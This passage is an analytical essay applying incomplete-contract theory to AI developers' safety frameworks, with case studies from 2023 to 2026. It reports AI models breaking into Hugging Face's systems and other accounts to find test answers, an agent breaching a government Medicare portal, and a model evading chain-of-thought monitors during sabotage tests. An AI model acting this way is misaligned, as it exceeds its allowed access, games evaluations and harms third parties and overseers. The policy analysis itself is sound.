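The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires more on this point than most developers require of themselves. A company that signs the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, working from broad types of harm such as risks to public health, public security or fundamental rights. Its testing must include some open-ended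 exploration of the model to look for unexpected behaviour.

Starting from types of harm should help a team foresee the danger from the agent in the drug company's laboratory. A team that asks only about weapons may overlook an ordinary customer with no bad intentions. If it asks how the model could damage public health, it is more likely to think of a laboratory accident. The code can't guarantee that anyone will think of one, but it makes signatories spend time on the question.

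California's Senate Bill 53 is narrower. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. An accidental pathogen might well fall outside all three categories, because nobody wanted a weapon, murder and assault generally require intent, and the agent did what its user asked.

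The Californian law requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but a developer can complete the review without adding anything, and the law's definition of the dangers it covers stays the same until the legislature amends it. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and says its document for regulators applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. If developers generally work this way, whether a danger outside the legal definitions is covered will depend on the voluntary text.

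### Contracts as relationships

A text that changes can still bind people, and the American legal scholar Ian Macneil pointed out that many of the most important agreements work this way. His *Contracts: Adjustment of Long-Term Economic Relations* (1978) contrasted two kinds of deal. A driver who buys petrol at a motorway station and never returns makes a discrete exchange, and the two sides can settle everything on the spot. An employer and an employee who work together for twenty years can't, because the job, the pay and their expectations of each other will change. They won't settle a dispute in the nineteenth year by consulting only the letter the employee signed in the first.

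Macneil called agreements of the second kind relational. In a relational contract, people judge a dispute against the whole relationship as it has developed, including the original document. They rely on shared norms, such as keeping to their roles and being willing to adjust when circumstances change. A developer could defend a living framework in a similar way, arguing that anyone judging its conduct in 2026 should consider what it has learned and how it has behaved since 2023, not just whether it kept every sentence of its first policy.

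But Macneil also distinguished between ways of making a long contract flexible. The parties can tie a term to an outside standard, such as a price index. They can have a third party decide, such as an architect who certifies a builder's work. Or they can let one party set the terms, which requires the most trust. Most of the flexibility in safety frameworks is of this last kind.

Economists often use "relational contract" more narrowly, for a promise that people keep because breaking it would cost them future business. We can use this idea to work out when concern for its reputation will be enough to make a developer keep a safety promise. Suppose breaking the promise would save $200 million now and cost $30 million a year in lost trust, starting next year. If the developer discounts the future at 10% a year and expects to be in business indefinitely, the loss is worth $300 million today,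 so it keeps the promise. If it expects the competition to end in three years, and its reputation not to matter after that because it will have either won or been ruined, the loss is worth only about $75 million, so it breaks the promise.

Leading developers expect the next few years to be decisive, so concern for their reputation may restrain them least when their models are most dangerous. Reputation also works only through people who can take something away from the company. Customers and staff can leave, but someone who lives downwind of a laboratory has no relationship with the company to end.

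### Norms that fill the gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield point out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019) that people cope with incomplete instructions partly by relying on context that the words leave out. Their paper is about instructing AI systems, not about company policies. It compares a reward function, the formula that defines what an AI system pursues, to an incomplete contract.

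One of their examples is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward doesn't account for vases, the robot will knock it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round it. The employment contract doesn't cover vases either, but the worker knows that employers dislike breakages, that a court or a manager would take the employer's side, and that colleagues would think badly of anyone who broke things to save time. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers will have to find ways for AI systems to draw on these outside norms, because no designer can write them all into the reward.

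The comparison can also apply to the companies, although this goes beyond their argument. When an engineering firm promises to build a "safe" bridge, building codes, professional bodies and court decisions supply much of the word's meaning. If the firm leaves out a routine inspection, it can't easily argue that the contract failed to mention one. When an AI developer promises a "strong argument" for safety, the phrase has much less established meaning. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for outside review of the kind it wants, and it treats its own reviews as an experiment.

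The norms may develop with use. Once several reviewers have publicly examined several safety arguments, a developer that omits something the others included will be expected to explain why. Courts developed the meaning of "reasonable care" in much the same way, one case at a time, but they needed many accidents to do it, and each accident left enough survivors to learn from it. For now, a developer that states a purpose must itself decide most of what that purpose means.

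### Principles both sides have discussed

David Frydlinger, a lawyer, and Oliver Hart propose a way for the parties to create some of these norms deliberately. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019), they suggest that businesses in a long relationship write guiding principles, such as loyalty, honesty and equity, into their contract. The parties would discuss what each principle means before they need it, then use the principles to deal with events the contract doesn't cover.

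The proposal follows from Hart's work on resentment. In Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart's example of the machine part, the seller argued for a price of 47 and the buyer for 43, because each started from a different part of the same clause. Suppose the two had also agreed to share any unforeseen gain equally. Both would then arrive at 45, and neither would have a reason to do worse work afterwards. The principle brings the two sides' ideas of fairness closer together, even though it describes the event no better than the clause did.

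Frydlinger and Hart describe how a health authority and a group of hospital doctors on Vancouver Island, who had been on bad terms, worked out principles of this kind together. The case shows that people will put such terms into a real contract with money at stake. A single case can't show that the principles caused any improvement, since two sides willing to spend months discussing loyalty may already have been on the way to getting along.

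Under a principle of loyalty, each side must give the other's interests the same weight as its own. An AI developer would have to carry out a promised round of testing whenever the delay would hurt it less than skipping the tests would hurt the public. If the delay would hurt the developer more, it could skip the testing, but under a principle of equity it would still have to help the people who bore the extra risk, for example by paying for better detection of disease outbreaks.

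In Frydlinger and Hart's arrangement, however, the parties negotiate their principles with each other, and each can object when the other strays from them. A company that writes and interprets its principles alone can use them to explain its decisions, but they do little to constrain those decisions. Anthropic would get closer to Frydlinger and Hart's arrangement if it worked through examples in advance with outsiders who had no stake in its success. They could discuss what the policy's purpose would require if a rival released a dangerous AI model, or if the only reviewer fell ill a week before a launch. The answers would leave many cases undecided, but Anthropic would need to explain any later decision that contradicted them.

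### What it costs to adapt

Changing an agreement is expensive even for people who trust one another. Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis measured the expense for California highway paving contracts in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014). The state's engineers specify the work before contractors bid, but the road often turns out to need something else. The two sides then have to agree on the new work and its price, sometimes while crews and machines stand idle.

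Contractors expect this and bid higher to cover it. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis used the bids to estimate that adapting costs between 7.5% and 14% of the winning bid, on top of the cost of the extra work itself. That was much more than the contractors' profit from limited competition, which had usually been auction economists' main concern.

Safety frameworks have no bids, so the percentage from the highway contracts can't be applied to them. Some of the highway cost comes from haggling, which a developer avoids by amending its framework on its own. But each change still creates work. When a threshold changes, staff have to redo their assessments, outside testers may have to rebuild their tools, and readers must work out whether the new text is stricter or looser than the old one. If every developer revised its framework as often as Anthropic, a policy institute with two people following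 twelve companies could spend much of its year comparing versions.

Paving is also fairly predictable, and the engineers could have avoided some of the changes by specifying the work more carefully. In an earlier paper, *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Bajari and Tadelis argued that the right contract depends on how complex the project is. For simple work, the buyer should specify the design fully and fix the price. For complex work, where changes are almost certain, the buyer should leave the design looser and pay the supplier's costs, because the two sides then have less to fight over when the design changes. But a supplier whose costs are covered has little reason to keep them down.

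AI development looks more like the complex project, which favours an open text. An open text has a matching drawback: a developer that can revise any rule has less reason to work hard to meet one. The same reasoning favours fixing the simple parts. Rules about keeping logs, reporting incidents or giving reviewers access don't depend much on what the next danger is, so a developer that reopened them every few months would accept the drawbacks of changing them for little benefit.

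### When the promisor fills the gaps

One objection is that a company will fill the gaps in its own favour. It could do so without being dishonest, because the people who decide what the purpose requires will also know what a delay would cost, and they will find it easier to believe arguments for proceeding.

Anthropic's record of changes offers a partial test. If the company used its freedom mainly to help itself, its revisions should loosen the rules far more often than they tighten them. Here are some of the smaller changes in the record:

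| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development | Stricter |
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, not three | Looser |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
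| July 2026 | Unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all regular-clearance staff | Looser |
| July 2026 | The company must disclose when it has redacted a public report | Stricter |

Some of the small changes made the commitments stricter and others made them looser, which counts against the crudest form of the objection. But a simple count is misleading, because none of the stricter changes in the table matters as much as the loss of the promise to pause. Several of the stricter changes added procedures, which burden a company less than holding back a product.

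The timing of the May 2025 change is also awkward, because Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put the standard into effect. It explained that the biological threat involved large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, so the few employees able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. That may well be correct, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time would also have had good reason to accept this argument, and readers cannot tell from the published explanation which was the case. In the February 2026 rewrite, according to GovAI, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy without giving a reason.

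Public goals have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The goal was demanding and, by the company's account, useful, but Anthropic chose it, chose the measure of success and judged the result. GovAI describes the whole arrangement as a company grading its own homework.

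A fixed text doesn't remove this problem, because somebody still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The more it costs a company to admit that one has, the stronger its incentive to deny it. Suppose an honest declaration costs a company $3 billion under a strict rule and $100 million under a flexible one. The strict rule protects the public better if the company is honest, but it also gives the company thirty times as much financial reason to read an ambiguous test in its own favour. If outsiders can't check the result, the flexible rule may lead to more truthful reports, though each report will protect the public less.

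Outside review improves both kinds of text, and some evidence suggests it can work. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the models' catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact confidential information from the review, and METR could reveal whether it had done so. Anthropic accepted public disagreement on a point where a more favourable finding would have suited it, although METR could not make it act on the review.

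A company can also use its discretion for the public's benefit. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy in force that day, which dated from July, commits Anthropic to delay only in a few situations that depend on its competitors. It leaves the company free to take precautions in other situations, and in it Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

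This is better evidence of good faith than any wording, because holding back products costs money. It doesn't show that the company would do the same when far behind a rival, or that the pause will last as long as the public would want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that the field should slow down enough to proceed safely, and calls for laws that would make testing, auditing and risk assessment compulsory. Anthropic would have little need of such laws if it were confident that its stated purpose was enough to guide it and its rivals.

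Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work within AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to host some. They could help with the problem of timing. A reader of the May 2025 change sees only the published argument, but an evaluator inside the company might know whether the security team had raised it a year earlier or the week before a launch.

Insurance law suggests another remedy. Courts often read an ambiguous policy against the insurer, because the insurer wrote it and could have been clearer. A safety framework could include a similar rule, under which the more cautious reading applies until the developer publishes a change. Developers would then benefit much less from vague wording, but they might be tempted to replace broad purposes with narrow terms that are unambiguous but leave gaps of their own. The rule would therefore also have to protect the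 stated purpose, so that a developer could not use a narrow clause to avoid a broad aim.

A waiting period would be easier to apply. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can loosen a rule and rely on the looser version within hours. If every loosening took effect only after 90 days, a developer could not loosen a rule in time for a launch planned for next month, though it could still tighten rules immediately. A developer could plan further ahead, but it would have to announce the change three months before the launch, giving its critics and staff time to object.

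## What AI safety frameworks did not foresee

How much of a framework a developer should leave open depends on what kind of surprise is likely. Another clause might have been enough for a danger the drafters knew about and left out, but better drafting would not have helped with one that nobody could have thought of. There are enough documents from five episodes at Anthropic and OpenAI between 2023 and 2026 to tell, in most cases, which kind of danger was involved.

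### A danger with no threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability was the main reason for holding it back, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The company instead offered the model to a few organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

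Anthropic's policy did not require any of this. The third version, adopted in February, covered four dangers, which did not include cyberattacks. Because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than earlier models, Anthropic had to publish a discussion of how the model changed the analysis in the latest Risk Report. It did so and found that catastrophic risk was still low in all four areas, though it was less confident about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. None of these findings ruled out a general release. According to a footnote, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

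Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic had spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The company had never done this before, and did it to get some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems.

Anthropic had foreseen the danger. In its first policy, in 2023, it named cyberattacks, alongside biological weapons, as an area where later models might become the main threat to national security. In the October 2024 version, it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and said it might consider giving users different levels of access to models with advanced cyber skills. It did something very similar eighteen months later. But for cyber operations, the 2024 version set no threshold and required no restrictions.

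The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes do more than its policy requires. But no rule governed how long the restriction would last or what conditions had to be met before it ended. Anthropic could have released the model the following week without amending its policy.

### A threshold with no safeguards behind it

OpenAI did have a threshold for cyberattacks, and in August 2026 it had to use it. Its framework, last revised in April 2025, still only required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

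On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a set of stricter controls and a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Work that met them could continue. The rest of the story took less than four weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
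|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be at the Critical level |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra was at the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" Astra's development, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt". OpenAI could defend the milder response by pointing out that it had so far concluded only that Astra might be at the Critical level. It could also argue that the clause requires a halt only until the company has specified its safeguards, so a developer that writes down new controls on the day of the finding could continue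 development that day. But another part of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during the development of a Critical model, which is stricter than requiring the company to specify them.

The two-week pause is hard to count as the promised halt. OpenAI later explained that it followed a security incident in July, and it covered only certain training. The company held back its largest run for longer, and on 18 August a significant number of projects were still waiting to meet the new requirements. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitored. These were real burdens, and a company that wanted only to look careful could have chosen lighter ones.

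By the time OpenAI formally declared that Astra was at the Critical level, it had already decided that the safeguards were good enough, so the halt clause never clearly required it to stop. The drafters may have intended this, since the framework tells staff to start on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But it also means a developer can avoid a mandatory halt by keeping its finding provisional until the safeguards are ready.

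Outsiders had little to check that decision against, because the framework contained no Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before a model reached this level, but on 18 August it still described the revision as future work. The company did publish evidence about its safeguards. It reported that in one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

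OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in that reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. But Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions. A Critical standard would have had to settle questions such as whether this improvement in behaviour makes up for the loss in monitoring.

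The danger did not surprise OpenAI, which had described it in some detail in its framework. A comparison with Anthropic suggests that having such a clause is a weak predictor of how cautious a developer will be. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release although it had no cyber threshold, while OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning despite an instruction to halt. The two decisions were months apart, though, and OpenAI had spent some of that time building protections.

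### Harm from a test

The security incident in July happened during internal testing, which OpenAI's framework treated mainly as a source of information. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a test of their cyber abilities and were looking for the answers. They also got into four accounts on other services. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, already assessed at the High level for cybersecurity. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

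OpenAI's framework applied mainly to deployments, such as models the company planned to release and significant agents it used only internally. It could also cover a model at a chosen point in development if the company's forecasts suggested a severe risk then. At the High level, the framework required security controls during development and protection against misaligned behaviour in any "large-scale internal deployment". A developer could reasonably say that a test is not a deployment. The framework discussed testing at length, but as the way to find out whether a model was dangerous.

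The testing rules called for one of the conditions that made the July test risky. OpenAI told its staff to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, so that they could measure what a determined attacker might get out of it. OpenAI ran the July test with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses on its public products. After later testing, it said it believed those product safeguards would have prevented the incident. The drafters had good reasons to want tests without refusals, but they did not add a rule about how securely staff had to contain the models.

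OpenAI fairly called the incident unprecedented, but it had already listed the danger in its own table. In explaining why High cyber abilities mattered, OpenAI had warned that a model able to work for long periods might bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) or monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to keep track of every other risk. METR, an outside group, had also argued in January 2025, three months before OpenAI revised its framework, that AI models can be dangerous before a developer releases them.

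A more immediate warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about what agents were doing during an evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff on call investigated and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. A clause about sandboxes would not have helped much if the people who saw the alert judged it harmless.

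After the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It also shut down the prototype and brought in METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI had not been monitoring every training and testing run in which models used tools, but it now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

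In June the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, the same uncertainty would be a reason to pause. This is very close to the cautious default that Grant and Quiggin's argument supports, and the rule can work without anyone predicting what a model will do next. But it depends on the monitors detecting something, and on staff not being too quick to declare an alarm false when they are under pressure to finish a test.

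The Medicare breach is harder to classify. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 July, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The portal held aggregate figures on health spending. Albanese said it was believed at that stage that nobody's personal information had been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

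It is unclear whether the agent was being tested, being trained or doing ordinary work, which affects whether the framework applied. An agent that OpenAI was using across the company might count as an internal deployment. An agent in a test would fall into the same gap in the framework as the models that attacked Hugging Face. In either case, the damage fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

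Albanese also complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. The disclosure section of OpenAI's framework covers telling the public about a model's test results and safeguards, but not warning owners when a model has entered their systems. On 16 September, eight days before Albanese's complaint, the company had introduced a separate policy for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of such cases. This policy fills part of the gap, but a public report is a poor substitute for promptly contacting the people affected.

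### A threshold set too low

A developer can also include a danger in its framework and get it wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A model would cross that threshold if it succeeded at half the tasks on a list.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, set at a wide range of software tasks that would take a skilled person between two and eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint triggers more testing and faster work on safeguards, but does not require the safeguards immediately. The company had decided that this much autonomy did not by itself justify ASL-3. It added a threshold with a stricter requirement for models with a more advanced ability, that of greatly speeding up AI research.

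The original could have been too strict. For example, a model might need to complete ten steps in a row to copy itself and stay running. If it succeeded at each step half the time, it would pass a test that requires a 50% success rate, but it would complete all ten steps only about once in a thousand attempts. These numbers are invented, and a model that can retry failed steps would do much better. Still, passing half of a list of separate tasks is weak evidence that a model could survive while people were trying to shut it down.

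OpenAI came to a similar view. In April 2025 it moved autonomous replication from the categories it tracks to those it only researches, because its account of how the harm would come about was not mature enough. This is only partly independent confirmation, since OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that part of its new framework parallels Anthropic's revised policy. OpenAI's planned response is also odd, because if a model turns out to have the ability, the company will respond by moving the category back to the tracked list.

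Nobody has been able to test whether Anthropic was right to relax the rule. The company activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons, so its more autonomous models had those safeguards anyway. The attack on Hugging Face shows that models can now do harm over a long series of steps without human direction, but those models were far more capable than the 2023 list of tasks required. The threshold may have been too low for the models of 2024 and still have addressed a real danger.

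### Rivals and governments

The largest change to any of these frameworks came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. The company cited slow government action on AI safety, a policy shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, and its worry about less careful rivals.

Anthropic had addressed reckless rivals in its first policy, in 2023, which allowed for a substantial loosening of its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

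That clause covered a bad actor and an emergency. Anthropic did not describe the more ordinary situation in which several competent, somewhat careful firms keep releasing better models. By October 2024 it had come closer to describing it. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because it would be adding little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how great the overall risk was and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

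OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, with tighter conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

Developers had been thinking about competition all along, and by 2025 both companies had a written response to it. In 2026, going ahead became easier to justify. The older clauses required a developer to point to a particular rival and a particular failure, and to explain itself at the time. Under the 2026 policy, competition is a standing reason not to promise a pause at all. An honest developer might well prefer this to invoking an emergency clause every few months, but developers no longer have to show, case by case, that anyone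 else has behaved badly.

The 2023 text dealt less with government inaction. The emergency clause assumed there would be officials to consult and made no provision for governments that declined to regulate or wanted developers to move faster. People close to the policy had considered the problem. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, Amodei called such policies a prototype for regulation and said they were not meant to replace it. The month before, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the idea of these policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that regulation was still needed because companies were unlikely to adopt voluntary commitments universally or to have adequate oversight.

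A company whose policy depends on future regulation could have written down what it would do if none arrived, such as publishing a new plan after a set date. It could also have planned for governments changing their minds. Four months after Anthropic complained of slow government action, the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models. A company that loosens its promises because governments have done little should say which government actions would lead it to tighten them again.

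### Very little came out of nowhere

A surprise can be something that nobody foresaw, something the drafters foresaw but left out, something they wrote in without a response, or something they wrote in and got wrong. The episodes fall into these groups as follows, with the last episode split because Anthropic's two reasons have different histories:

| Episode | Kind of surprise | What it seemed to call for |
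|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's cyber abilities | Foreseen but left out | Tightening |
| Astra at the Critical level | Written in without a response | Tightening |
| Hugging Face | Foreseen but left out, as a danger of testing | Tightening |
| Medicare portal | Probably the same, but the stage is unclear | Tightening |
| Anthropic's autonomy threshold | Written in but mistaken | Loosening |
| Rivals' conduct | Written in but mistaken | Loosening, according to Anthropic |
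| Government inaction | Foreseen but left out | Loosening, according to Anthropic |

Some of these cases are borderline. OpenAI did write a response for Astra, but "halt" was a placeholder for safeguards it had not designed. Anthropic's emergency clause was mistaken only in that it covered a much rarer situation than the one the company ended up in.

No episode is clearly one that nobody foresaw, although this depends on how specifically the event is described. Many people had thought of a model escaping from its test environment, but it is much less likely that anyone had written down that a model would break into another company to find the answers to an exam. Tirole's distinction applies because the drafters could foresee the contingency without being able to describe the form it would take. A rule about containing models during tests would have covered the break-in without describing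 it.

Hindsight makes foresight look more common than it was. If critics publish 500 warnings and 20 come true, someone will have predicted each of the 20, but nobody could have written clauses for all 500. This objection is reasonable when warnings come only from outside, but it is weaker here because the most important ones were in the developers' own documents, so their staff did not have to pick them out of hundreds. Anthropic had flagged cyber operations in its policy, and OpenAI had described both the Critical level and models that bypass sandboxes.

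But five episodes can't establish how rare true surprises are. Even if nobody had foreseen a third of all the surprises developers meet, five episodes picked at random would include none of those about 13% of the time. These five were also not picked at random. They come from two companies that publish a great deal, and somebody recognised and wrote about each one. Dangers that nobody has thought of are the most likely to go unnoticed or be classified as something more familiar.

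Even a company's own records may arrive late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed four more incidents on 16 October 2026 and had flagged two of them as critical. OpenAI did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened. Anyone who sorted the known incidents in September would have missed them, and a later list may differ again. None of the five episodes caused anything like the mass deaths that frameworks exist to prevent, so they are also a poor guide to how developers would behave in a catastrophe.

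### Which way the surprises pointed

The surprises that gave developers reason to tighten their commitments came from the models. Mythos Preview and Astra turned out to have dangerous skills, and OpenAI's agents got into other people's systems. Developers also had reasons to loosen commitments, and these surprises came mostly from their own situation. Either a rule seemed stricter than the danger justified, or keeping a promise when other developers did not had become a burden.

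Outsiders can agree much more easily about the first group. Hugging Face could confirm that someone had broken into its servers, but nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that a pause would do more harm than good, because that depends on what rivals would have done. Government inaction doesn't obviously justify loosening a developer's rules. If no regulator is going to catch the developer's mistakes, those rules arguably need to be stricter.

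The developers also handled the two groups differently. When a surprise called for more caution, they acted first and left the framework for later. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a rule requiring it, and the July version of its policy still has no cyber threshold. OpenAI announced its new monitoring while the revision of its framework was still to come. When a surprise called for less caution, Anthropic changed the text of its policy. There are exceptions. For example, the revision that relaxed the autonomy threshold also added the one for AI research.

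Both habits are understandable, because a developer facing an emergency can't wait for a board to approve new wording, and a developer that wants to be released from a written promise has to amend it or break it. But if the pattern continues, the loosening will be written into the frameworks, while much of the tightening will depend on decisions that executives can reverse without publishing a new version. A developer could correct this fairly easily by adding each emergency precaution to its framework within, say, 60 days, or explaining why it decided not to.

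## Can harm be foreseen when its cause cannot?

A commuter choosing between two roads doesn't need to foresee every ambulance or lane closure if they have a good estimate of how long each road takes. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses this example to show that unforeseen events are sometimes harmless. An outcome commitment treats AI catastrophes in much the same way. A developer that promises to keep the chance of a thousand deaths below one in 100,000, "by any route", has to estimate that chance without knowing the routes.

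The commuter's estimate comes from hundreds of journeys, and the average already includes the delays. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes. Maskin conceded that such forecasts may be too much to expect, and suggested that people's limited foresight might explain why contracts are incomplete. But in 2002 he thought nobody yet had a useful and realistic model of limited foresight.

### Estimates by analogy

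Tirole suspects that people who can't picture future events reason from similar cases and adjust for the differences. A company funding an unusual research project, for example, might look at how its earlier projects turned out. But the two parties to a contract will usually have different cases in mind, and may disagree about how far a comparison holds. Tirole therefore doubts the usual assumption that both parties have the same information when they sign. He doesn't expect discussion to bring them to agreement unless their interests coincide.

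Suppose a developer compares its new model with its last ten, none of which caused a disaster, and puts the chance of a thousand deaths at one in a million. A critic compares the model with laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, and puts the same chance at one in a thousand. If the limit is one in 100,000, the developer's estimate is below it and the critic's is a hundred times above it. They disagree about which past cases are relevant, so further tests of the model may not resolve the disagreement.

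A clean record is weak evidence about rare events. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, a combined 300 years of model use without a catastrophe would rule out an annual risk above about 1% per model. Ruling out an annual risk above one in 100,000 would take 300,000 years of use, and the result would apply to a new model only if the earlier models were as dangerous.

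### Keeping options open

People can prepare for surprises without quantifying them. Suppose a diner has to choose a menu today for a dinner several months away. If they knew what they would want, a menu of fish and steak would be no better for them than their preferred dish alone. So a diner who prefers the longer menu to either dish alone must be unsure what they will want, even if they can't say what might change their mind.

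In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) showed that, under mild conditions, a diner with such preferences acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by its best dish under each taste. Suppose two tastes are equally likely. Under the first, fish is worth 10 and steak 4. Under the second, fish is worth 2 and steak 8. Either dish alone is worth 6 on average, but a menu with both is worth 9, so the diner would pay up to 3 for the choice. In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies.

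A developer might keep a model on its own servers, where it can withdraw the model later, instead of publishing the files that would let anyone run it. The developer could have good reason to pay for the option to withdraw the model even if it can't name any event that would make it do so.

But the price someone will pay for an option doesn't reveal a probability. An option worth 3 could reflect a 30% chance of gaining 10 or a 3% chance of gaining 100. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, found that in Kreps's original theory, very different lists of future tastes can explain the same choices. They added lotteries between dishes to the menus, which identifies the list of tastes, but a small chance of something important can still look the same as a large chance of something minor. Their theory also covers people who want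 fewer options because they fear temptation, as a developer might before a profitable launch.

Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the diner really has a list in mind or only acts as if there were one. The irrelevance theorem seems to require a real list, because a diner who only acts as if they had one can't write it into a contract.

### Why ordinary models leave out the unknown

An unforeseen event is one that people have not thought of, which is different from one they consider impossible. If a safety team has never thought of a danger, asking whether it might happen may change their plans, even though the question contains no evidence. A team that had already given the danger zero probability would learn nothing new from the question.

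Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who can buy an umbrella, save the money or invest it in Haiti. This person has thought about rain but not about a revolution:

| What happens | Umbrella | Savings | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, no revolution | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Rain and revolution | 5 | 0 | −100 |
| Dry, no revolution | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Dry, with revolution | 6 | 8 | −100 |

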